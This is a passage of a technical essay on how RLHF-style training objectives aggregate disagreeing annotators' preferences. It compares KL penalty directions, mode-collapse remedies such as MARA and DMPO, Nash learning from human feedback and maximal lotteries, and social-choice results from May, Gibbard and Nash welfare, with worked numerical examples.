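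A weak penalty can produce a concentrated target. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Equal rewards can also produce a concentrated target, because they preserve the reference model's odds between two responses, whatever the value of β. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely afterwards. Equal rewards also preserve these odds under a forward KL penalty.

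When rewards and reference probabilities pull in opposite directions, β decides which response is more common. The two responses tie when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) ).

In the 70/30 vote, the majority's response has a reward 0.85 higher than the minority's. If the reference model favours the minority's response by 90 to 10, the two responses are equally common at β = 0.85/2.20, or about 0.39. Above that value, the minority's response is more common.

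A forward KL penalty also does not turn training into a forward KL fit, which minimises KL(h || π) for a fixed target h. A small increase in π(y) changes the penalised objective at a rate of r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y), and changes −KL(h || π) at a rate of h(y)/π(y). These rates agree up to a constant c only if h(y) = β π_ref(y) + (r(y) + c) π(y). Unless all the rewards are equal, the right-hand side changes whenever π does, so no fixed target exists. Fitting π to π* by forward KL would require supervised training on samples from π*, which are hard to obtain. Methods that generate many responses and train only on the high scorers approximate this training.

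### Raising the rewards of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target by changing the rewards. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for what counts as a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one most likely under the reference model, z, as an anchor. Every good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ),

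while the others keep their own. In the formula for the optimal policy, π_ref(y) now cancels, so all good responses end up equally likely.

In a test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, was asked for a random number that is either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. With ordinary training, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and earned the same rewards. MARA worked and ordinary training failed with both penalty directions.

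Equal rewards don't fully explain those failures, because perfect optimisation would have kept the base model's odds between 1 and 2. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* looks at the path of training instead. When a policy follows the gradient of average reward, the log odds between answers i and j change at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and wrong answers make up the other 10%. Both correct answers beat the average by 0.1, but the rates are 0.06 and 0.03, so the more common answer pulls further ahead. This derivation leaves out the penalty, which pulls the odds back towards the reference model's, though only weakly when β is small.

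The paper's remedy divides each reward by the answer's current frequency. It did well on problems with a known list of valid answers. The trained model found 44% of the valid causal graphs, compared with 16% under GRPO. The figures were 90% and 32% on a second task, and 61% and 9.5% on a third.

MARA's results on open-ended prompts were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and sampled ten answers to each test prompt. On average, 3.9 of the ten were distinct after training with the same basic algorithm without MARA, 4.1 with MARA and a reverse KL penalty, and 4.6 with MARA and forward KL. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the increase with forward KL is notable. A separate measure of how much the answers differed in meaning showed no improvement. In a drug-design task, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules at the lower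 of two thresholds.

### Gains from mass-covering methods

Other experiments seem to support the usual explanation. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries and measured how many problems it could solve in at least one of several attempts. On the two query benchmarks it had 16 attempts:

| Training | Query benchmark used in training | Second query benchmark | Mathematics |
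|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL method | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

The two directions are practically tied on the benchmark used in training. The forward KL method did better on tasks outside training, where it kept abilities that the other methods lost.

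The method also changes more than the direction of the divergence. Before training, the researchers sampled eight answers per prompt from the starting model. If at least six were correct, they removed the reward for that prompt and trained the model to reproduce one of its own correct answers from that sample. Harder prompts kept the reward and had no penalty. Nothing pulled the policy away from the stored answers on the mastered prompts, so a flexible model could have matched them under reverse KL too. The experiment is good evidence for rehearsing old answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of direction. The researchers also had success with the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. But when Huang and colleagues added a Jensen–Shannon penalty to GRPO, accuracy on mathematics eventually collapsed, as it did with a KL penalty.

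Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, and propose distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO) to approximate forward KL. For each group of eight sampled answers, DMPO sets a target proportional to exp(r/α) and adds a term to GRPO's loss that pulls the policy's shares within the group towards this target. They tested DMPO on optimisation puzzles, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored its answers against those of a conventional solver. DMPO averaged 43.9% against GRPO's 40.1% on text puzzles, and 43.1% against 38.4% on puzzles with images.

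The added term isn't a KL divergence in either direction. The researchers used squared error because forward KL's gradients can become unstable, and squared error is symmetric. What changes most is the target. By their own analysis, plain GRPO corresponds to α near zero, with all the weight on the best answer. DMPO worked best with α around 1, and since rewards ran from 0 to 1.1, the best possible answer got only about three times the weight of the worst. DMPO's output also had lower entropy than GRPO's, so the better scores did not come from a more spread-out policy. (A different method with the same name, in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025), does use forward KL, estimated by reweighting samples.)

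If the target matters more than the direction, reverse KL towards a spread-out target should also preserve variety. *GFlowRL* (2026) states that this objective leads a policy to cover all high-reward answers in proportion. But FlowRL, an earlier method of this kind, scored 38.9% on the image puzzles, barely above GRPO, and found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three tasks in the inverse-frequency experiments. Both tests come from researchers proposing a rival method. FlowRL may have done poorly because it learns from the model's own samples, which contain few of the answers that the model produces too rarely.

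### From correct solutions to groups of people

Almost all of these experiments involve problems with several correct solutions. The same formula for the optimal policy applies to annotators who disagree, because it depends only on the rewards and the reference model. The difficulty of learning answers that the model rarely samples also applies. The equal-reward case is less relevant, since a reward model usually gives two opposed opinions different scores.

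Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds makes sense in mathematics, where one correct solution is enough, but it works badly when annotators disagree. A model that gave a 30% minority's answer only 1% of the time would still have a 92% chance of producing it at least once in 256 attempts. The model would look diverse on that test even though almost every user would see the majority's answer.

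The remedies aren't designed to reproduce the annotators' proportions either. If both responses in the 70/30 vote pass MARA's threshold, they become equally likely, and so would a response that only 1% of annotators prefer if it passed too. If only the majority's response passes, MARA doesn't make the minority's response more likely. The threshold would therefore determine which opinions count, and choosing one is much easier to defend when a program can check the answers.

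Dividing rewards by frequency makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. This seems closer to what a divided population needs, but with Bradley–Terry scores the result depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary. Scores of 1.85 and 1 would give 65/35, while scores of 10.85 and 10, which fit the same votes equally well, would give 52/48. Using win rates as the rewards would return the 70/30 vote split exactly, but with three responses even win rates fail to match annotators' first choices. In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators like A best and 40% like B best, the average win rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 would give A 40% of the answers, B 47%, and C 13%, although nobody likes C best.

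## Rules that follow the majority

Whether a training objective favours the majority depends on how majority rule is defined. The definition is easy for two responses, where the one that more annotators prefer wins and equal support means a tie.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that satisfies four conditions. It treats all annotators alike (anonymity) and both responses alike (neutrality). It takes into account which response each annotator prefers, but not how strongly. And if a response is winning or tied and another annotator switches to it, that response wins outright. The proof is short when the number of annotators is even. Only the number of votes for each response can matter, because the rule treats annotators alike and ignores the strength of their preferences. Neutrality requires a tie when the numbers are equal. One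 switched vote must then break the tie, and further switches in the same direction can't reverse the result.

Some of the rules in earlier sections fail one of these conditions. The logarithmic pool takes account of how sure people are, so 30% of annotators who are very sure of B can outweigh 70% who mildly favour A. The usual KL penalty isn't neutral, because the reference model may give one response a higher probability before anyone votes. May's theorem covers only rules whose output is a winner or a tie, so it gives no reason to reject the linear pool, which can produce a policy that chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%.

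### Condorcet winners and cycles

With three or more responses, the natural extension is the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative in a head-to-head comparison. When 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the Condorcet winner is A, although B has the higher Borda score.

Sometimes no response is preferred by a majority to every other response. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. Whichever response a model always gives, there is another that two thirds of annotators prefer.

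A reward model can't represent a cycle, because its scores put the responses in a single order. Here every response wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score, and training leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged. A small change in group sizes can upset this balance. If the groups are 34%, 33% and 33%, the fitted scores are about 0.013 for A, 0 for B and −0.013 for C. With an even reference model and β = 0.01, training then gives A 75% of the probability, B 20% and C 5%.

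### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery deals with cycles by choosing a probability distribution instead of a single response. Let M(x, y) be the majority margin, the share of annotators who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution q,

Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y) ≥ 0.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p over responses such that, for any other distribution q, annotators on average prefer a response drawn from p at least as often as one drawn from q. It is also the best strategy in a game where two players each name a response and the player whose response fewer annotators prefer pays the other the margin. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, so a maximal lottery always exists.

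To find one, it is enough to check p against each single response. In the cycle with equal groups, every margin is 1/3, and the three checks are

against A: (p(C) − p(B)) / 3 ≥ 0

against B: (p(A) − p(C)) / 3 ≥ 0

against C: (p(B) − p(A)) / 3 ≥ 0.

Together they require p(C) ≥ p(B) ≥ p(A) ≥ p(C), so each response gets one third. The game is rock, paper, scissors.

When the groups differ in size, the same calculation gives p(A) = 1 − 2w_C, p(B) = 1 − 2w_A and p(C) = 1 − 2w_B, where w_A is the share of annotators who like A best, and likewise for w_B and w_C. This holds as long as no group has more than half the annotators.

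| Shares whose favourite is A, B, C | Maximal lottery over A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 33⅓%, 33⅓%, 33⅓% | 33⅓%, 33⅓%, 33⅓% |
| 45%, 30%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 49%, 25.5%, 25.5% | 49%, 2%, 49% |
| 51%, 24.5%, 24.5% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

In the second row, C has the fewest supporters but gets four times B's probability. C beats the leader, A, and B loses to it. A response gets probability in the lottery by beating strong rivals, and the number of people who like it best matters only indirectly. In the last row, A becomes a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability.

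With only two responses, A and B, a cycle is impossible. If 51% of annotators prefer A, the margin is 0.02, and the check against A becomes −0.02 × p(B) ≥ 0, which holds only if p(B) is zero. The rule therefore always chooses A, just as it would if 99% preferred A.

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) argue that lotteries suit decisions that recur often, such as which song an internet radio station plays next. A language model that answers the same question many times is similar. But apart from exact ties, a maximal lottery mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. If annotators split 51/49 between two answers, the model would never give the answer that the 49% prefer.

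Cycles seem to be uncommon in elections. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. They also cite simulations with 15 voters and a standard model of political preferences, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% with fifty. A prompt has far more than fifty possible responses, so cycles may be more common among them, though many of those responses are rewordings of one another.

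### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training a language model on this game directly. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The preference model doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula, so it can represent a cycle. It also depends much less than a reward model on which responses the developers sampled. Changing that sample can reverse a reward model's ranking.

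The policy then plays against an opponent. At each step, each writes a response, and the policy's reward is the predicted probability that its response wins. The opponent changes during training. In one version it is a geometric mixture of the current and initial policies, and in another it approximates an average of past policies. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a KL penalty this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

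Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation. The equilibrium can be hard to reach, because training a policy against an opponent that keeps changing can become unstable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible instability in simple self-play and proposes a stabilised version with a convergence proof.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the Nash solution fits diverse preferences better than reward training does. Their example is a nearly even three-way cycle, where hard optimisation of a reward picks one response and the Nash solution gives each response a probability close to one third. In the 34/33/33 population above, the maximal lottery is similarly (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). The argument holds for cycles, but annotators who split 70/30 over two responses disagree just as much, and the Nash solution then always picks the majority's response.

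In practice, developers keep a KL penalty toward the reference model, which softens the result. The equilibrium policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) exp(W(y)/β), where W(y) is the probability that y beats a response from the policy itself. With two responses, W(A) − W(B) always equals the share who prefer A minus one half, so the vote multiplies A's odds by exp((P − ½)/β). With an even reference model, A's probability is:

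| Vote for A | Reward training, β = 0.1 | Nash learning, β = 0.1 | Reward training, β = 0.01 | Nash learning, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 52% | 98% | 73% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 88% | about 100% | about 100% |

At the same β, Nash learning leaves the minority a larger share than reward training does. The comparison is a little unfair because β multiplies the same penalty in both methods, but Nash learning balances that penalty against a win rate, which can't exceed one, while reward training balances it against a reward gap, which can grow without limit. Still, a developer who switched from reward training to Nash learning without changing β would get a less lopsided model, even though Nash learning is the method that follows the majority as β goes to zero.

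### Can a different payoff preserve proportions?

The payoff in the game can be any function Ψ(P) of the win rate P. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equilibrium always puts all its probability on a Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if Ψ(P) < Ψ(½) for every P below ½ and Ψ(P) ≥ Ψ(½) for every P above ½. The log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), meet both conditions, and under the Bradley–Terry model they turn the game into ordinary reward maximisation.

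This makes the method robust to errors in the preference model, as long as the model puts each win rate on the correct side of one half. But for a 51/49 vote, an error of two percentage points would move every answer from one side to the other.

For populations without a Condorcet winner, a stronger property is that the equilibrium always stays inside the Smith set. This is the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group, such as the three members of a cycle. For continuous payoffs, Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that this property holds only if Ψ(P) + Ψ(1 − P) is also the same for every P. Some preference models that developers use don't meet this condition, because their predictions for "x beats y" and "y beats x" may not sum to one.

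Finally, they show that no smooth payoff that a model could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees, in general, that the equilibrium will match a target policy reflecting the full spread of preferences, which is the aim of preference matching. This holds even if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The majority-following games therefore offer variety only by mixing over a cycle, in proportions determined by the margins.

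### What singles out maximal lotteries

Many rules elect Condorcet winners, so the case for maximal lotteries needs other support. Brandl and colleagues base theirs on two conditions. Population-consistency requires that if a rule allows the same lottery for two separate groups of annotators, it also allows that lottery for the merged group. Composition-consistency applies to copies, such as a response B and a paraphrase of B that every annotator ranks next to each other. Adding the paraphrase must not change the probability of another response A, and B's probability must be split between the two wordings as it would be if they were the only options. For example, if A and B each had probability 1/2, and the two wordings alone would get 2/3 and 1/3, then A should keep 1/2 and the two wordings should get 1/3 and 1/6.

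No rule that names winners without assigning probabilities satisfies both conditions. Maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that does, given technical requirements such as continuity. The Borda score fails the test with copies, since three paraphrases of B changed the winner in the earlier example.

Random dictatorship comes close to satisfying both conditions. It draws one annotator at random and adopts that person's favourite, so it satisfies population-consistency, and paraphrases of B don't affect A. It fails only because B's supporters alone decide between the wordings of B, while composition-consistency requires that all annotators influence that choice. That seems a weak reason to prefer a rule under which 49% of annotators can get nothing. Brandl and colleagues give a second characterisation, which replaces the requirement about dividing B's probability with one that Condorcet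 winners must win. This excludes random dictatorship more directly, but it assumes the majority principle that a critic would dispute.

The theorem also fits language models imperfectly. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it from population shares to finite numbers of voters and shows that it needs an infinite supply of possible alternatives. A limit on response length makes the supply finite. Other rules can then satisfy the conditions, though any lottery they choose is still approximately maximal.

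Real paraphrases cause a bigger problem, because annotators rarely treat them as exact copies. Halpern and colleagues note that even a very close copy can change the lottery. Suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer A to B, but rewording B leads 0.2% of annotators to switch from A to the new version. If most annotators also prefer the new wording to the old one, the model switches from always answering A to always giving the reworded B.

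### How much average satisfaction is lost

Majority rule ignores how much people care, so it can lower their average satisfaction. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how large the loss can be. Each annotator in their model has a private utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). The number s (β in the paper) sets how strongly differences in utility affect choices. At s = 10, an annotator whose utilities for two responses differ by 0.1 picks the one they value more 73% of the time, and an annotator whose utilities differ by 1 almost always does.

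Distortion here means the highest average utility any policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of the achievable average utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each annotator provides one comparison. Take s = 10 and suppose that about 5% of annotators value one response, a, at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few strong preferences for a exactly balance the many weak preferences against it, so annotators split evenly on every pair of responses. The average utility of a is five times that of any other response, but no method can identify it from these comparisons, and guessing rarely finds it when there are many responses.

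The smallest distortion that any method can guarantee in this setting is

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

or about s/2 when s is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this. Reward-based training without a KL limit has a distortion of at most the square of that number.

| Sharpness s | Nash learning | Reward-based training, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

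For large s, the distortion of reward-based training is at least about s, twice that of Nash learning. According to the proofs, Nash learning does better because a Nash policy at least ties with every policy, including the one with the highest average utility, which limits how far it can fall behind that one. The Borda winner is guaranteed to do well only against the average response. Comparing it with the best response therefore takes two steps, through that average, and the curvature of σ reduces accuracy at each step.

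The difference is larger when training must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy within that limit, but the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with s. In the example behind this result, nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response c that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits c's results well but ranks the other two responses, a and b, in the wrong order. The KL limit prevents the policy from giving c often, so it has to choose between a and b, and it favors the worse one.

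This example needs comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's own output. Developers often sample the compared responses from a similar model, and Gölz and colleagues have no exponential result for the case where the two distributions match. Their bounds also describe the worst case, not how often either method does badly.

The guarantee for Nash learning doesn't depend on the direction of the KL divergence. The proof requires only that the permitted policies form a closed convex set, where "convex" means that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. A limit on forward KL, reverse KL or chi-squared divergence produces such a set.

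A low distortion does not mean that majority rule maximises average utility. In an earlier example, the response that 10% of people found offensive won most comparisons despite its lower average reward, so Nash learning without a penalty would always return it.

### Fixed and moving opponents

Vojnović studies networks of models in which the quality of a response is how well it does against an opponent. The opponent is either fixed or consists of the observed models' current policies. In both cases compared here, each model stays near the geometric mean of the policies it observes.

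In the earlier three-model example, the first model has a quarter of the influence and a reward gap of 6, against an opposite gap of 1 for the other two. Changing the opponent reverses the result:

| Opponent | First model's push | Other two models' push | All three converge on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, quality given by rewards | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | first model's favourite |
| Moving, quality given by win rates | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 | other two models' favourite |

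In the second row, each push is a win rate minus one half. A reward gap of 1 gives a win rate of 73%, so the push is 0.23. A gap of 6 gives a win rate of nearly 100%, so the push is close to its maximum of 0.5.

The cap on win rates contributes more to the reversal than the opponent's movement does. Suppose a fixed opponent gives each response equally often, and quality is the win rate against it. The example includes a third response, whose value is 0.3 under the first model and 0.5 under the others. The other two models' push is then about 0.18, compared with 0.13 for the first model, so the response they rank highest wins here too. Vojnović's theorem for fixed opponents allows any scores as inputs, but a preference of strength 6 counts in full only if the scores come from outside the comparisons, for example from a reward model.

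Win rates also don't measure how many models prefer each response, because a model with a mild preference sometimes chooses the other one. If the first model had 40% of the influence, its push would be 0.20 against 0.14, and its favourite would win most comparisons even though models with 60% of the influence prefer the alternative. The same is true of human annotators who waver, so Nash learning follows the majority of choices, which may differ from the majority of people.

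With a moving opponent, Vojnović proves only that the network's collective policy, averaged over rounds, is close to a maximal lottery of the influence-weighted win rates. Individual models may never settle, and the result doesn't guarantee that they all adopt the majority's favourite. It also requires influence to flow in every direction among the models. If the first model is frozen and the other two learn from it without affecting it, those two end up giving the first model's favourite 71% of the time and their own 26%.

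### Which objectives are majoritarian

An objective follows the majority if its best policy gives a Condorcet winner all the probability, however narrow the majorities are and whatever the reference model favours, provided the reference model gives the winner some probability. With two responses, this is May's majority rule. Brandl and Brandt use a stricter definition, which they apply to Germain Kreweras's version of maximal lotteries, where only the winner of each pair counts and not the margin. That version gives each response a third of the probability in any three-way cycle, including the 45/30/25 one. Both Kreweras's version and the one that uses margins choose the Condorcet winner when there is one.

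| Objective | Two responses | Three or more responses | Majoritarian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, no penalty | majority takes all | Condorcet winner takes all | yes |
| Reward model fitted to true majority labels, β near zero | majority takes all | Condorcet winner takes all | yes |
| Reward model fitted to percentages, β near zero | majority takes all | Borda winner takes all | only for two responses |
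| Average total variation, annotators who never vary their answer | majority takes all | largest group takes all, even below half | only for two responses |
| Reverse KL averaged over groups | a very sure minority can lead | a very sure minority can lead | no |
| Either KL order, to everyone's pooled answers | shares of the answers | shares of the answers | no |

The two objectives that follow the majority in every case do so because they use pairwise comparisons and have either no KL penalty or a negligible one. At any fixed β above zero, a KL penalty in either direction leaves some probability on the losing responses, and the majority's favourite can still be rare if the reference model favours other responses strongly enough.

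## Rules that give groups proportional shares

A proportional rule makes the probability of each group's favourite answer proportional to the group's share of the population, so the model gives a 30% minority's favourite about 30% of the time. A model that follows the majority may never give the answer that 49% of annotators prefer.

In the simplest case, supervised training on written responses already gives groups proportional shares. Suppose each annotator has one favourite response and always writes it. The linear pool, which minimises averaged forward KL, then gives each response a probability equal to the share of annotators who wrote it. Random dictatorship, which draws one annotator at random and adopts that person's favourite, gives the same probabilities. If annotators sometimes write something other than their favourite, the pool matches how often they write each response, which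 can differ from the share of annotators who favour it.

### Honest voting and lotteries

Random dictatorship is unusual among voting rules because it never gives voters a reason to lie. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which rules have this property. Each voter submits a ranking without ties, and the rule returns a probability π(y) for every option y. Voters judge the result by their expected utility, Σ π(y) u(y). A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other voters submit.

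Drawing one ballot at random and choosing its top option is strategy-proof, and so is holding a majority vote between two options drawn at random. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or allow only two options to win.

A further condition, ex post efficiency, requires that an option get no probability if everyone prefers some other option. A rule restricted to two options fails this condition whenever everyone prefers a third. With three or more options, a strategy-proof and ex post efficient rule must therefore be a lottery over dictators. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. If the rule also treats all voters alike, each voter is equally likely to be the dictator.

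The theorem helps classify some of the earlier rules. In the example where 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, making probabilities proportional to average win rates gave A 40%, B 47% and C 13%. Drawing two responses and one annotator at random, then letting that annotator choose between the two responses, gives the same probabilities. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, but it isn't efficient, because C gets 13% although everyone prefers B to C.

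Strategy-proofness also limits how closely a rule can follow the majority. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) finds that, among strategy-proof rules, the randomized Copeland rule guarantees a Condorcet winner the highest probability. This rule gives each option a probability proportional to the number of majority contests it wins. With ten responses, a Condorcet winner wins nine of the 45 contests, so its probability is only 20%. Random dictatorship can give a Condorcet winner zero probability, since everyone might rank it second.

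Later work has mostly confirmed Gibbard's result. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) shows that limiting the utilities voters can have doesn't help much if some voters may be nearly indifferent between their top two options. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) also derives random dictatorship for rules that can select sets of options.

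This is consistent with the complaint by Freeman and colleagues that averaging rewards exaggeration, since they and Gibbard assume different preferences. Their citizens want a particular division of a budget, while Gibbard's voters never want a division for its own sake, because a lottery is worth at most as much to them as its best outcome. Annotators resemble Gibbard's voters if they care about the answer a user gets, and the citizens if they care about the overall mix of answers.

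Gibbard called mixtures like random dictatorship "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". A community that votes only once has to accept whichever ballot is drawn. Brandl and colleagues argued that lotteries suit recurring decisions better, and Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, add that the probabilities can then be shares of time or money, with no chance involved. But a user who asks a language model a question only once still gets a single draw.

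### Conditions that single out averaging

Random dictatorship takes rankings as inputs, while the linear pool takes probability distributions. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) lists the economist Michael Intriligator's 1973 work among the first formal studies of social choice with probabilities. In *Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975), society averages its members' probabilities and then draws an option from the average.

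Two conditions guarantee that society's probabilities are a simple average of individual probabilities. First, if nobody would choose y, society's probability for y is zero. Second, if one person's probability for y rises by some amount, society's probability for y rises by a fixed multiple of that amount, whoever the person is. Society's probability for y is then a constant times the sum of individual probabilities. With n people, the constant must be 1/n for society's probabilities to sum to one.

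Another argument for linear pooling concerns merged responses. If developers count "yes" and "certainly" as one answer, it would be odd for the result to depend on whether they merge the two before or after combining the annotators. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* credits the classic characterisation of linear pooling to Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981. McConway's version uses this merging condition.

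To see why it leads to averaging, suppose the combined probability of every response comes from one formula F, applied to the list of probabilities that the annotators give it. If a and b are the lists for two responses, merging requires

F(a + b) = F(a) + F(b).

Since F can't be negative, it must be a weighted sum. The weights add up to one because the combined probabilities do. The argument needs at least three responses, because merging the only two would leave nothing to compare.

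The condition seems natural for language models, which can word one opinion in thousands of ways. But Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only pool with external Bayesianity, which means that pooling and updating give the same result in either order. So the axioms don't settle which pool is better unless one already knows which property matters more.

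### When both groups would prefer a compromise

Suppose 70% of annotators favour A, 30% favour B, and both groups value a third response, C, at 0.9. Each group values its own favourite at 1 and the other group's favourite at 0.

| Rule | A | B | C | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Condorcet winner | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
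| Highest average utility | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Random dictatorship never chooses C because it is nobody's favourite, yet both groups would do better if the model always gave C. Forward KL fitting also never chooses C when annotators write only their favourites, because C never appears in the data.

Gibbard used an example of this kind to prove a second corollary. A rule is ex ante efficient if no other lottery would give everyone a higher expected utility. Suppose a rule makes one voter the dictator with probability 0.7 and otherwise lets the others decide, and the others all share a different favourite. If everyone values some compromise at more than 0.7, they would all prefer it for certain to the lottery. A similar compromise exists whenever the rule gives more than one person a chance of being dictator. With three or more options, the only rules that are both strategy-proof and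 ex ante efficient make the same person dictator every time.

Rankings don't contain enough information to solve the problem. If both groups valued C at 0.1 instead of 0.9, their rankings wouldn't change, but the 70/30 lottery would then be better than C for both. A rule that handles both cases well has to take into account how much people like their second choice.

### The Nash welfare rule

The Nash welfare rule chooses the policy that maximises

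Σ_i w_i log U_i, where U_i = Σ_y π(y) u_i(y)

is group i's expected utility. It takes its name from John Nash's work on bargaining. Because of the logarithm, raising a group from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising an equally large group from 0.4 to 0.8. A group left with zero would make the sum minus infinity, so the rule gives every group something.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability towards any response y can't raise the sum. This means that

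Σ_i w_i u_i(y) / U_i ≤ 1 for every response y,

with equality for the responses the policy uses. Always giving C passes this test. Both groups have a utility of 0.9, and the left-hand side is 0.78 for A, 0.33 for B and 1 for C.

The rule doesn't always choose the compromise, however. Its choice depends on how much the groups value C:

| Value of C to both groups | A | B | C | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% |
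|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0 | 75% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 or more | 0 | 0 | 100% | same as C | same as C |

In the middle row, the majority gets the same utility as under random dictatorship, and the minority gets 50% more. Maximising average utility would instead choose A, whose average is 0.7 compared with 0.6 for C, and would leave the minority with nothing.

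The Nash rule needs a meaningful zero for each group's utility. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) studies a smoothed version that is less sensitive to people who get zero utility. If the smoothing adds a constant ℓ to every utility before taking the logarithm, and only A and B are available, A's probability becomes 0.7 + 0.4ℓ. A then gets 90% when ℓ is 0.5 and 100% when ℓ is 0.75 or more. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so developers can't use them directly in the Nash rule.

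### Approving several responses

Aziz and colleagues avoid this problem by asking each voter only which options they like. Group i has a set S_i of approved responses, and its utility is π(S_i), the probability that the model gives one of them. The Nash rule maximises Σ w_i log π(S_i).

If every set contains a single response, this is the supervised training objective, and its solution is random dictatorship. With larger sets, the Nash rule is still a forward KL fit. To show this, let q_i be any distribution over group i's approved responses, and let π(· | S_i) be the policy restricted to those responses and rescaled. Then

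KL(q_i || π) = KL(q_i || π(· | S_i)) − log π(S_i).

The first term on the right is zero when q_i matches the restricted policy, so the minimum of the left-hand side is −log π(S_i). Maximising Nash welfare is therefore the same as minimising Σ w_i KL(q_i || π) over both the policy and the distributions q_i. Fitting the q_i along with the policy determines which of the acceptable answers each annotator's share supports, whereas ordinary supervised training fixes each q_i in advance from what annotators wrote.

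One can find the solution by alternating two steps. First, each group divides its share among the responses it approves, in proportion to their current probabilities. Then the linear pool of the groups' resulting distributions becomes the new policy. Responses that many groups approve gain probability in each round.

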